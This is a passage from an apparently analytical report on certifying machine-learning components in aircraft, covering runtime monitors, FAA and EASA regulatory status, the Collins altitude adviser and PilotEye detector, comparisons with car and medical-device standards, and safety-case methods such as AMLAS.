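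The guarantee also applies only at the points in the table. The system for turns records the intruder's direction in steps of 9 degrees. For an intruder 9,000 feet away, rounding to the nearest step can shift its apparent position sideways by about 700 feet. The original collision-avoidance tables blend the scores from neighbouring points instead of rounding.

An earlier safety net, from 2021, divided a reduced set of situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to try to prove that the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. If the verifiers couldn't prove this for a box, the system used the table there. This is a good way to combine proof with a backup, because a failed proof means using some extra memory but doesn't leave a gap in the safety argument. The proofs covered only one value for the time to the closest approach and one speed for each aircraft.

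Safety nets suit functions with few inputs and a known answer for every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly. If the system for turns allowed 20 speeds for each aircraft instead of one, its table would be 400 times as large. Nobody could make such a table for camera images. A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the original table. Similarly, Katz and colleagues pointed out that their proofs show that the networks give certain advice, but not that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision.

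### Monitors and fallbacks

Developers who can't check every answer in advance can monitor the system's behaviour in operation. A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that watches a component and rejects or replaces any output that breaks set limits. The simplest kind restricts the output. For example, ordinary code could prevent a learned steering system from turning the nose wheel by more than 5 degrees at high speed. Other monitors hand control to a simpler system or stop the aircraft.

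Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a design for an aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network. Three monitors check the aircraft's position, using inertial sensors, GPS and conventional image processing. A selector picks whichever monitor currently has the highest confidence, and a "contingency manager" lets the aircraft continue, slows it or stops it. The monitors use conventional algorithms, and the design relies on mathematical proof for the selector and the contingency manager. These parts have written requirements and readable code, so developers can apply the ordinary checklist to them at the level the hazard requires.

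A monitor is attractive because it can replace one infeasible test with two feasible ones. Suppose the target is no more than one instance of dangerous steering in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this directly would take about 30 million hours of testing without a failure. But if the network steers dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses no more than one such error in 1,000, the system meets the target. Testers could support the first figure with 30,000 failure-free hours and the second by showing that the monitor catches 3,000 errors without a miss.

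The second figure has to apply to the errors the network actually makes. Suppose that half of them happen in low sun, and that the monitor also uses a camera and misses one in ten of these low-sun errors. The system would then steer dangerously about 50 times as often as the target allows. Tests with artificial errors in good light would not reveal this. GPS doesn't depend on sunlight, which is a good reason to use it in the monitor.

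A monitor must also act early enough. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, propose monitors based partly on reachability, which means calculating where a system could go next. For example, an aircraft might be taxiing at 10 metres per second, pointing 3 degrees towards the edge of the taxiway. If the brakes take a second to respond and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it travels 35 metres before stopping and drifts about 1.8 metres sideways. If the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position could be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to intervene when the aircraft still appears to be 3.8 metres from the edge. On a taxiway with only 4 metres to spare on each side, the monitor would stop the aircraft for almost any deviation.

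False alarms are also a problem. A monitor that checks the aircraft's position ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks will stop the aircraft unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of taxiing. Collins Aerospace lists avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway among its aims, since another aircraft may be about to land there.

### Knowing when the answer is wrong

The main difficulty with monitors is finding an independent way to recognise a wrong answer. If a simple program could always tell whether an image contained a runway sign, developers could use it instead of the network.

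This objection is weaker for taxiing because checking is easier than steering. The network might need to keep the aircraft within half a metre of the centre line, while the monitor only has to detect drift before the aircraft leaves the pavement. A GPS receiver that is accurate to 2 metres is too crude for steering but may be good enough for checking. A monitor could also compare detected signs with a map of the airport, though the map wouldn't include a temporary sign that workers put up that morning.

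A network that detects other aircraft is much harder to check. If the other aircraft transmits its position, a monitor can compare that with the network's output. If it transmits nothing, and there is no radar or second type of sensor, the monitor can't distinguish a missed aircraft from an empty sky. A filter that rejects unfamiliar images may help when the lens is dirty, but the network can also miss an aircraft in an ordinary image.

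Even if a monitor recognises every error, the aircraft still needs a safe way to respond. Paul and colleagues designed a runway alignment system with three cameras and three networks, each with a filter that rejects unusual images. They classified both wrong steering and the loss of steering as potentially catastrophic, because either would happen while the aircraft is moving fast along a runway. When one filter rejects an image, the other two cameras can still provide an answer. But heavy rain could affect all three cameras at once, and the filters would then leave the system with no answer instead of a wrong one. To make rejection safe, the aircraft needs another source of steering information that works in the rain, or a pilot who can take over in time.

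The FAA also commissioned an assessment of both approaches. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report on work from 2021 to 2024, evaluated methods for verifying learned components, monitoring them in operation and managing failures. It identifies a need for better ways to handle model uncertainty, and recommends new standards specific to AI and more research on real-time monitoring. It concludes that safe use in critical systems still requires significant advances in assurance and certification. The work ended before the 2026 competition and safety-net study, but neither solves the problem of recognising a wrong output from a camera-based system.

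How much either approach can contribute therefore depends on the function:

| Function | What proof can add | What a conventional backup can add |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice based on a complete table | Selected rules for every situation within a range | The right answer wherever the network disagrees with the table |
| Estimating a part's remaining life from sensor readings | Limits on the estimate and on how it responds to changes | A fixed date by which mechanics replace the part anyway |
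| Steering along a taxiway from camera images | Stability under small changes to known images | Position checks, followed by braking |
| Steering on the runway after touchdown | The same | Safe only if another system or a pilot can steer |
| Spotting aircraft that don't transmit their position | The same | Very little without another sensor that can detect them |

For the last function, developers still depend mainly on test data. They can reduce the risk by limiting how the aircraft uses the network's output. If the network only points out aircraft that the pilots may have missed, and the pilots keep looking out of the window as carefully as before, a missed detection leaves them no worse off than without it. That condition is hard to guarantee, because pilots may look less carefully once they get used to a system that is usually right.

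## What have aviation authorities accepted so far?

The two best-documented attempts to get a learned component approved both involve systems that only advise a pilot. One suggests a cruising altitude, and the other points out aircraft that the pilot may not have seen. The FAA has agreed on how the maker of the altitude adviser can show that the system meets the rules. The traffic detector was partway through its audits in mid-2025, and nobody appears to have announced its approval since.

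Both projects began without a finished standard for learned components, and there still isn't one. The general safety rules for aircraft equipment already apply to neural networks, but most of the documents that explain how to apply them are drafts, plans or optional guidance. This was the position in autumn 2026:

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | In force since August 2024 | Tells the EU what to consider when it writes aviation rules on AI |
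| EASA's proposed specifications (NPA 2025-07) | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | Systems that assist people or work with them |
| EASA's concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance since March 2024 | The same, mainly for supervised learning |
| EASA's concept paper, issue 3 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds advanced automation and other kinds of AI |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy since July 2024 | Principles and planned work, with no requirements |
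| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; publication due by the end of 2026 | Frozen models from supervised learning, up to level C |

### Europe's proposed rules

The EU's AI Act affects aircraft through existing aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that officials who write rules about AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

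EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to individual aviation domains. According to its summary of NPA 2025-07, EASA also intends to extend the framework later to parts of aviation outside Article 108. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not published its responses to the comments in September. Until both proposals are final, a company that wants to install a neural network in a cockpit has no settled European requirements written for that purpose.

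EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. A Level 1 system supports a person's decisions, a Level 2 system decides or acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention. The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. The third issue of the concept paper explores Level 3, including operations where EASA expects the human user to be remote or absent. These levels are separate from development assurance levels. The altitude adviser and the traffic detector both fit the definition of Level 1, but the adviser is at assurance level D and the detector is at level C.

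Applicants don't have to wait for the final rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA can set requirements for a single project through "special conditions" and "certification review items", which it bases on the concept paper. For now, EASA will accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, and none at level A or B. A network must also meet its assigned level in full, even if it is a small part of a larger system.

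Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA mentioned no approved product and listed aircrew assistance among the uses industry was still exploring. The paper is a short overview, so it doesn't rule out an approval. That month, EASA also showed ten AI systems to conference visitors in what it called the AI Olympics. According to Ryan, the finalists included a cockpit decision aid, and visitors voted for the medals, but being a finalist is not certification.

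### The FAA's case-by-case method

The FAA's regulations already require an applicant to show that equipment performs its intended function and that any failures have acceptable consequences. In its roadmap, the FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for learned components, and it hasn't proposed separate AI rules. It doesn't expect the existing software and hardware guidance to be adequate, because engineers can't derive a network's parameters from higher-level requirements or trace them back.

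The FAA fills the gap with issue papers, which it also uses to settle technical disputes in ordinary projects. The applicant and the FAA discuss what is new about a component, agree on what evidence would show compliance, and record the agreement. The FAA plans to turn the lessons from several such projects into position papers on particular uses of AI, and eventually into advisory circulars, which give general guidance to all applicants.

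The roadmap's timetable shows how early this work is. The FAA planned two draft policies for late 2024. One would ask applicants to disclose early whether they were using AI in a product or to prepare documents, and the other would list considerations for discussing a learned component. Position papers were due in early 2026, and the advisory circulars had no date. Neither draft policy appears to be public. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed nothing on 28 September 2026, but it doesn't show drafts whose comment period has closed.

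The distinction between "learned" and "learning" systems determines how companies can update their products. A company may use data collected in service to train a better version of a learned system, whose model is frozen, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. This could make frequent updates expensive, since retraining can change every parameter. A learning system would keep changing in flight, faster than anyone could assess its versions, so assurance would have to cover the learning itself. In 2024 the FAA expected assuring such systems to remain a research problem for more than three years and gave it a lower priority.

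The FAA wants to gain experience with learned systems where mistakes do the least harm, so it suggests starting with functions whose failure would be minor, and with small drones or experimental aircraft. On a small drone, level D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause a loss of control, because nobody is on board. The FAA also chose three kinds of application to study: networks that replace a slow calculation, networks that recognise something in an image, and networks that interpret the aircraft's surroundings.

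It hoped in 2024 that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible within three to five years. The FAA has since funded research on such systems, including Paul and colleagues' study of a level A runway alignment system. Their report carries a notice that it "does not constitute FAA policy", so a company could not cite it as an accepted method.

### The unfinished joint standard

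Both authorities are helping to write ED-324/ARP6983, the draft standard that introduced the machine learning constituent. Its first issue covers only models that are trained by supervised learning and don't adapt in service. Developers still begin with a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use this issue if the assessment puts a component at level A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for those levels. The SAE International and EUROCAE slides also place human factors and information security outside the first issue, although separate groups are working on both.

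The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That count doesn't show how much the members disagreed, because a comment can dispute an objective or only correct punctuation. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but it missed the June date. EUROCAE now lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026. It lists a companion report on use cases for June 2027, although the committee had planned to publish its use cases in the second quarter of 2026. Early users may therefore have the objectives for about six months before they have the use cases.

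Once the standard is published, the FAA and EASA would each still have to recognise it as an accepted means of compliance, as they did with DO-178C. Among other conditions, EASA requires the standard to apply to air traffic management as well as aircraft, cover the whole development of a learned component, and reflect practice from a wide range of projects. EASA also worries that the standard won't be ready in time to support the European rules.

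### Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser

Collins Aerospace and the FAA deliberately chose an easy first case. The Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best cruising altitude, which changes during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. The function is at level D because it only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them.

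Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the process went. Collins began by giving the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and how it trained the network, including the tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

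The FAA assessed this material within its existing certification framework. The two sides agreed on how such evidence could show compliance and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment.

The FAA required Collins's network to meet the same level of assurance as conventional software with the same function, even though the network was only one component of a larger program.

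At level D, that requirement is less demanding than it sounds, and Dmitriev and colleagues had already argued that a network could meet every objective. The Collins case adds the FAA's agreement to a method for a real product.

The right answer for this function can also be computed. Collins could presumably run the slow algorithm on the ground and compare its answer with the network's for as many flights as it liked. If the network suggested 33,000 feet when the best altitude was 37,000, the aircraft would burn more fuel, but air traffic control would still keep it away from other aircraft. Success with this sort of network is weak evidence about one that has to find a glider in a camera image.

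Bezzecchi and colleagues say the project shows that new machine-learning algorithms can pass through the existing process. But an approved issue paper only settles how a company may show compliance, and doesn't approve the equipment itself. They don't report that any aircraft is flying with the function. They give no accuracy figures, error limits or number of test cases, so outsiders can't judge how strict the agreed method is.

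### The PilotEye traffic detector

Avidyne, an American avionics company, and Daedalean chose the harder problem of detecting what else is in the air. Avidyne's *PilotEye A.I. Vision System* (2023) describes PilotEye as an extra set of eyes that can detect birds, drones and aircraft that don't broadcast their positions. *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, gives the example of a glider descending silently through a light aircraft's path. A camera on the engine cowling detects the glider early enough for the pilot to turn away, perhaps before the glider's pilot has seen the light aircraft. In the partnership Avidyne announced, Daedalean contributes the neural networks and a method for certifying them, and Avidyne contributes its experience of designing, building and certifying hardware.

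PilotEye has no slower algorithm to supply the right answers, and its developers can't list every image that contains a glider. It is also at level C, which Dmitriev and colleagues could argue for only by using a second network. If PilotEye were approved, that would show that authorities will accept a network without such an algorithm or list, which the altitude adviser does not show.

Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* says that the conventional parts of the system follow the usual system, hardware and software standards, and that regulators assume work wasn't done if the evidence for it is missing. Daedalean hopes to go beyond level C in later products, and writes that reaching level A takes more verification but no change to the implementation. This is plausible for hand-written code, but there is no agreement yet on what further verification a neural network would need.

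The FAA and EASA are following the project together. According to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, which Daedalean sponsored in June 2025, delegations from both agencies had made several week-long visits to the company and completed two of the four stage-of-involvement audits. AOPA wrote that the third would begin that summer. Auditors normally leave test results until the third audit, so passing the first two would mean that the regulators had accepted how the company was working but had not yet formally reviewed most of the evidence on the detector's performance.

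The companies' target dates have slipped repeatedly. In July 2022, Avidyne expected certification the following year (Thurber, 2022, *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics*). Its president, Dan Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that there was "some risk" to one of its targets because the system was so new. By June 2025, Daedalean expected certification by the end of that year.

The project's owner then changed. In August 2025, the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean for about $225 million. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that Destinus would prioritise advanced uncrewed aircraft. Destinus (2026) announced in January that it had completed the purchase and that Daedalean would continue to support civil aviation. But the same announcement, as carried by ASDNews (2025), emphasised military uses such as navigation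 without satellite signals and sensors for interceptors. Those products may offer a quicker return than a pilot aid that needs civil certification from two authorities.

By autumn 2026 there was no public sign that PilotEye had been approved, failed an audit or been withdrawn, so the project could be close to completion or stalled. The delay means that nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete route to approval at level C. Funding, hardware or a change of priorities could explain it, so it doesn't show that a network can't meet that level.

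Daedalean also had unusual advantages. It helped EASA develop learning assurance, and it worked with the FAA on a runway landing system in research meant to help shape certification requirements, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*. A company that hadn't helped develop the methods would probably find them harder to apply. An applicant reading the guidance for the first time would also give regulators a better test of whether it is clear.

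### Standards first or applications first

EASA sets general objectives before approving products, while the FAA learns from particular products before writing general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first".

Published objectives let a company estimate the work before it spends years on a product, and let outsiders criticise the requirements before anyone has a financial stake in the outcome. They also make it easier to treat competitors alike. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods discourages companies from using AI. Issue papers do little to reduce that uncertainty for anyone outside the project. A second company with an altitude adviser can learn from Bezzecchi and colleagues what kinds of evidence Collins offered, but not how much evidence was enough.

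The FAA argues that nobody yet knows enough to write one good set of requirements. According to its roadmap, AI applications differ so much that a single guideline "might not be feasible, usable, or appropriate". An altitude adviser needs a comparison with a known algorithm, while a traffic detector needs images of rare encounters. Objectives broad enough to cover both may be too vague to help with either. EASA's objectives for the operational design domain have this weakness, because two competent teams could satisfy them with different lists of conditions. On a real project, the applicant and the authority have to settle such details.

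Starting with easy cases also has a drawback. If most of the early issue papers concern networks that replace calculations, the general policy may assume there is a reference algorithm, and so fail for camera-based systems, which have none. PilotEye is valuable to the FAA partly because it would correct this bias.

Congress has also looked at how slow issue papers are, though for new kinds of aircraft such as electric air taxis. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the process. The bill was still under consideration in August. Bill text dated February (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the FAA create stable policy on subjects that issue papers commonly address. This would move the FAA somewhat closer to the European approach.

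In practice the two approaches overlap. EASA handles its first applicants case by case, and the FAA is helping to write the joint standard. Both authorities begin with frozen models at the lower assurance levels. They also have a strong reason to converge, because an aircraft maker that had to produce different evidence for each might decide that a small network wasn't worth the cost. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that the two regulators were "concurrently watching each other's progress" on PilotEye to stay aligned.

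The sharper disagreement is over what the evidence should be about. The FAA worries that the draft joint standard concentrates on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished model. It has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then support with evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, and the last column here adds invented examples for an altitude adviser:

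| Characteristic | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | How often the network and the slow algorithm agree |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain, and outside it | What the network suggests for an aircraft heavier than any in the data |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model is in use | An average error of 300 feet |
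| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | A 99% chance of being within 1,000 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Whether 100 kg of extra fuel moves the suggestion by 4,000 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the valid inputs | Whether they include every range of weight, wind and temperature |

The FAA accepts conventional software largely on process evidence, much of which comes from people reviewing the design and code. People can't review a network's parameters in this way, but measuring the finished model makes up for part of the loss. Such measurement is practical at the lower levels. By the 3/T rule, about 3,000 failure-free hours would support the limit for a "minor" failure, and one aircraft flying eight hours a day could complete them in just over a year. At level A nobody can test for long enough,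 so the FAA's characteristics can't replace process evidence there.

The list also suits some functions better than others. An engineer can check whether the data for an altitude adviser cover every range of weight and temperature, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect a camera image. The FAA also uses "unintended behaviour" to mean outputs for inputs outside the operational design domain, but if a sign detector relied on green grass, its behaviour would be unintended even inside its domain. Records of where the images came from could help a reviewer notice that every sign stood on grass, so the joint standard's attention to data and development is still useful, even for an authority that mainly wants to see results.

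EASA's September 2026 paper advised authorities to consider the four themes of its framework (AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics) together "rather than as separate checklists". Traffic detectors such as PilotEye, which AOPA reports performs worse as visibility falls, show why. Suppose that in haze a pilot who keeps a good lookout misses 60% of nearby aircraft, and a detector misses 80%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 48%, so the detector helps. But if the pilot has come to rely on the detector and looks out so little that they miss 90%, together they miss 72%, which is worse than having no detector. One specialist could approve the detector's measured performance and another could approve the cockpit display, and neither would find this problem without asking how the detector's weakness in haze affects what the pilot does.

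## Do other industries' methods, or written safety arguments, do better?

Medicine has far more experience than aviation of approving learned components. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing such devices after approval. Carmakers also use neural networks, for example to detect pedestrians.

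Both industries have lists of required activities much like aviation's, but they also use safety cases, which are structured written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, whereas with a list, the people who wrote the standard decide what evidence is enough. Rushby found that this explanation is missing from standards like DO-178B.

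### Car standards and hazards without faults

The main car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) traces it to a general industrial standard, IEC 61508, and describes a V-shaped development process like aviation's.

Aviation sets its levels by how bad a failure's effects would be. ISO 26262 combines three scores: severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to cope (1 to 3). The total determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

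Suppose a fault could lock the steering at speed. It could kill people (3), cars often travel at speed (4), and few drivers could cope (3), so the total is 10 and the level is D. If engineers instead assumed that 99% of drivers could cope, the last score would be 1 and the level would drop to B. An assumption about drivers can therefore lower the required rigour by two levels, much as Boeing's assumption about pilots lowered the severity class of MCAS. ISO/TS 5083 extends the approach to self-driving cars, which have no driver to cope with a fault.

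ISO 26262 has the same weakness as DO-178C when the software is a neural network. For example, it highly recommends MC/DC at ASIL D, but testing with a single image can achieve full MC/DC of a network's code.

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers what *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls "correct but inadequate function". For example, a camera system may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat even though every part is working as designed. Under the standard, developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They improve the system or restrict its use in the known hazardous situations, and search for unknown ones, for instance by driving on public roads. This suits learned components better than a standard about malfunctions, because a network makes some errors even when it is working properly. But the search can miss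 rare conditions, just as random recordings of taxiing aircraft may contain no examples of them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI. Its process starts with a safety argument and a set of AI safety requirements, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the standard to a learned component that estimates how much charge a car battery has left. The developers used ISO/PAS 8800 for the model and the AI system around it, and ISO 26262 for the rest. They left out ISO 21448 because the system had no complex sensors. This division resembles the one aviation makes between a machine learning constituent and the rest of a system.

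*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the risk target for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. There is no settled way to do that for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. Pai found the same problem in aviation.

### Approving model updates in advance

IEC 62304, the medical counterpart of DO-178C, sorts software into three classes by whether a failure could cause no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death, and requires more work for the higher classes. Like DO-178C, it doesn't solve the problem that retraining a network can change any of its behaviour.

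Aviation deals with this by freezing each model and putting every new version through safety assurance before it flies. The FDA can instead approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make certain updates without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
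- a protocol for handling the data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The manufacturer still freezes the model between updates, but the FDA reviews the planned changes and the tests once, before the new model exists. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in their summary of the August 2025 version that other changes can still require a new application. The FDA also wants labels to warn users that the device has such a plan and that its performance may change, Healthcare Dive reported.

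One authorised example is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under Fibresolve's plan. The first version used only the scans. The second adds another network that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the system uses the first version if those details are missing.

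The plan required the update to meet the original device's thresholds. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detects, had to exceed 30%. Specificity, the share of other patients that it correctly rules out, had to exceed 80%. The developers also had to show that neither figure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more. They tested both versions on the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
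|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (217 patients without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed because both intervals lie well above −10. Both also include zero, so it may not be better than the original. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 corrected eight errors and introduced two new ones. An engineer could not have predicted which patients those would be, but the plan requires only that the overall result stay within limits.

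Such limits are acceptable here partly because a doctor makes the diagnosis. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the output as additional information in a wider assessment. Version 2 still missed more than half of patients with the disease and, like version 1, detected only 11.8% of those whose lung capacity was well preserved.

The fixed thresholds also prevent a gradual decline. If each version only had to come within 10 points of the one before, sensitivity could fall from 41% to almost 31% and then to almost 21% without breaking the rule. Reusing the test set is a weaker part of the arrangement. It makes the comparison more precise because both versions are tested on the same patients, but the set becomes less useful each time the company uses it to choose an update.

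The published account also comes partly from the manufacturer, since one of its five authors, Joshua Reicher, is the company contact in the FDA (2025) record. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the FDA approved the plan with the original device, but the FDA record lists the plan as authorised with a later clearance, on 7 November 2025.

Change control plans cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* criticizes a European proposal to adopt such plans on this ground, since developers of new AI systems often can't predict what they will want to change. The EU's AI Act already has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

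Aviation could most easily copy the idea for functions with a low pass mark, such as the altitude adviser. Three hundred patients were enough to test Fibresolve because its 10-point margin was wide. Showing that the runway sign alert meets Pai's limit would take at least 15,000 encounters without a missed alert, and the developers would have to repeat the test after every update, preferably with new encounters.

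### A small safety case for a pedestrian detector

The plan specifies how to test an update, but not why passing the test makes the device safe enough. A safety case is supposed to explain that. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, gives one method for writing the part about a learned component. It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a template for one part of the argument while they do the engineering.

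Their guidance includes examples from a car that must detect pedestrians at a crossing. Put together, they give an argument like this:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions |
| Context | The design of the car and its sensors, and the conditions in which it will drive |
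| Assumption | The engineers responsible for the whole car gave the detector the right requirement |
| Measurable requirements | Detect people with at least 93% accuracy and locate them to within 5 pixels, whatever their pose and in all the specified lighting |
| Evidence about the detector | Tests on images kept out of development, followed by tests of the installed component |
| Evidence about the work | Records showing that the data and the training method were suitable |

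The tests show that the detector meets the measurable requirements. Reviews and simulations support the step from those requirements to the claim. The process records give a reason to trust the test results, but nobody treats them as proof of safety on their own.

A defeater is a doubt that would invalidate the argument. Suppose that 1% of the people in the test images use wheelchairs and the detector misses all of them. It can still reach 93% accuracy by finding 94% of everyone else. The test result is correct, but it no longer supports the claim. The developers could report a separate score for wheelchair users, collect more images and retrain, or narrow the claim. Hawkins and colleagues describe a real imbalance of this kind in the training data for a model that predicts acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the patients were male.

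Another defeater concerns the assumption that detecting a pedestrian from 50 metres away leaves the car enough room to stop. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 19 metres if its system takes a second to respond, and another 38 metres if it then slows by 5 metres per second every second on a wet road. It needs about 57 metres in total, so it would not stop in time. No test of the detector would reveal this. AMLAS requires developers to state the assumption openly, and the safety case for the whole car has to support it.

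A written safety argument gives reviewers specific steps to challenge, but somebody still has to think of cases such as wheelchair users or wet roads. It doesn't save much paperwork either. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

### The Overarching Properties and ADIMA

Aviation has its own proposal for replacing lists of objectives with arguments. A working group collaborating with NASA and the FAA developed three "Overarching Properties", which Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, summarise. Earlier examples show what it means to lack each one:

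- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want. MCAS lacked this property, because its requirements allowed one faulty sensor to push the nose down repeatedly.
- Correctness: the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable conditions. The low-altitude alert with misplaced brackets lacked it.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect. The leftover rule that silenced the alert at high speed lacked it.

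An applicant argues that a product has all three properties and proposes evidence for each. This should make it easier to judge a substitute for an objective such as MC/DC, because the authority can ask which property the substitute supports.

Luettig and colleagues tried this on ADIMA, a system that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft computer by measuring how their voltage varies with current. They tested it with coloured LEDs for two uses: cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. One network classifies the LED's colour. Another compresses the measurements and then reconstructs them, and a poor reconstruction suggests an unknown device.

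The first network made no errors on its training and validation data, but it identified every motor and empty socket as an LED, usually with almost 100% confidence. That could be catastrophic, because sending lighting commands to the wrong device might start a fire. The second network handled these cases correctly. However, one set of measurements turned out to include a different type of green LED that nobody had planned for, and it behaved electrically like a blue one. The first network got the colour wrong, which is harmless in the cabin, and the second did not flag the LED as unusual.

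While writing the argument for emergency lighting, the team found several defeaters they couldn't remove. They couldn't show that their list of operating conditions was complete or that they had considered every device someone might plug in. They had no measure of whether they had tested enough, and they weren't sure they had found every source of unintended behaviour. The unexpected green LED shows these doubts were reasonable.

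The same team also compared its work with EASA's objectives and found 13 that it hadn't covered, although some didn't apply at level D and others concerned plans outside the project. One of the 13 was to verify that the operating conditions and data are appropriate, and the team knew of no reliable method for doing so. The team had found much the same gap through its safety argument, and neither the argument nor EASA's list provided a way to close it.

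The argument fit better in other respects. Many of EASA's objectives concern explanations for the crew, which ADIMA doesn't need because it has no contact with the crew. The Overarching Properties let the team choose relevant evidence and keep DO-178C for the conventional software. However, an authority must first agree to each applicant's choice, as the FAA does through issue papers.

The ADIMA researchers could publish a safety argument with gaps in it because they weren't asking anyone to certify the system. A company that needs to keep an aircraft in service has much less reason to look for gaps in its own argument.

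### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft type with a Ministry of Defence team. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), was scathing about the safety case.

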